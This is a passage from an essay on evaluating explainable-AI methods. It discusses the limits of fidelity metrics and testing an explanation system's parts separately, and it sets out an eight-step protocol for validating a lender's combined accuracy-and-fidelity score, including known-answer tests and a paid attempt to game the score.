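Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. A developer who wants to delete unneeded inputs should learn that age matters, but the same answer would mislead a scientist looking for factors connected with the disease. A regulator who finds that a hiring model uses applicants' sex also needs to know how the model uses it, because it may be correcting a distortion in another input.

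Haufe and colleagues conclude that fidelity metrics are not enough for purposes like the scientist's. This seems right, but it doesn't make the metrics wrong. X₂ is a correct answer if someone asks only which inputs the model's formula uses. People go wrong when they treat a fact about the model as a fact about the world. No proof can show that a formal definition captures what people wanted, so the researchers recommend agreeing on definitions with users and experts from several fields. They also accept that artificial data can show that a method is faulty but can never fully validate it.

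### Test the parts before the whole

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) recommends evaluating the technical parts of an explanation system separately from its effect on people. It compares this with software testing, where programmers test each component alone, then test the components together, and finally check whether the program meets users' needs. Researchers could, for example, test how LIME generates variants of an input separately from how it fits the explanation. If they test only the finished product with users and it fails, they can't tell whether the explanation was false or the interface was confusing.

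A false explanation that convinces users is also more dangerous than one they ignore, so improving the presentation first can do harm. The researchers in the report by Stumpf and colleagues likewise want to check that an explanation is technically sound before any user study.

Separate testing saves money, but Sokol and Vogt may propose too little testing with people. They suggest that a new method for counterfactual explanations needs only technical tests, because earlier studies have already tested this type of explanation with people. Yet they warn that results from one setting often fail to carry over to another, and the 2026 study of counterfactuals found different relations in different datasets. Presentation and content are also not fully separate. A designer who shortens an explanation to make it readable can change its fidelity, which must then be measured again.

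### A protocol for one metric

Suppose a lender wants to use the earlier score, accuracy − w(1 − fidelity), to choose between models and their explanations. The following steps would test the score. The pass marks are matters of judgement, so the lender should publish them before seeing any results.

1. Define the purpose. State who will use the explanation and what they may conclude from it, then define a true explanation for that purpose. For a refused applicant, it might be the inputs whose change, alone or together, would reverse the decision. If two analysts apply the definition to the same transparent model and get different answers, the metric has no clear target.

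2. Fix the settings. Choose w, the fidelity measure and the method of altering inputs. If the ranking of options reverses within the range of w that applicants, the lender and the regulator find reasonable, that counts against using a single score, and they should look at accuracy and fidelity separately.

3. Try known answers. Score true, false and placebo explanations of transparent models, including models with correlated inputs, several sufficient reasons and few refusals. The fidelity measure fails if false explanations often score as high as true ones, or if a rule that gives everyone the same answer scores well.

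4. Make harmless changes, then serious ones. Alter inputs in ways that leave the outputs practically the same, and afterwards scramble the model while keeping the old explanation. It counts against the metric if harmless changes move the score about as much as scrambling does, or if they reorder the explanation methods.

5. Pay someone to cheat. Ask an outside team to raise the score without changing any decision or explanation that a real applicant would receive. If the team gains as much as the usual gap between the best and worst methods, the lender can't use the score to compare products from competing suppliers.

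6. Compare the fidelity measure with human benefit. Run placebo-controlled studies on at least two tasks, with as many explanation methods as the budget allows, and calculate content effects separately for right and wrong advice. If the whole 95% interval for the correlation lies below the pass mark, higher fidelity scores do not predict benefit well enough, though they may still measure fidelity. An interval that includes both zero and the pass mark settles nothing.

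7. Check the weight. Use the same studies to estimate how many extra wrong decisions each mismatched explanation causes on average. A w below that number is too low.

8. Test again after a year of use. Repeat the known-answer tests, the attempt to cheat and the user studies with newly developed methods. If the new methods' scores vary as widely as the old ones' did but no longer go with true explanations or larger benefits, developers have learned to raise the score without improving what it was meant to measure.
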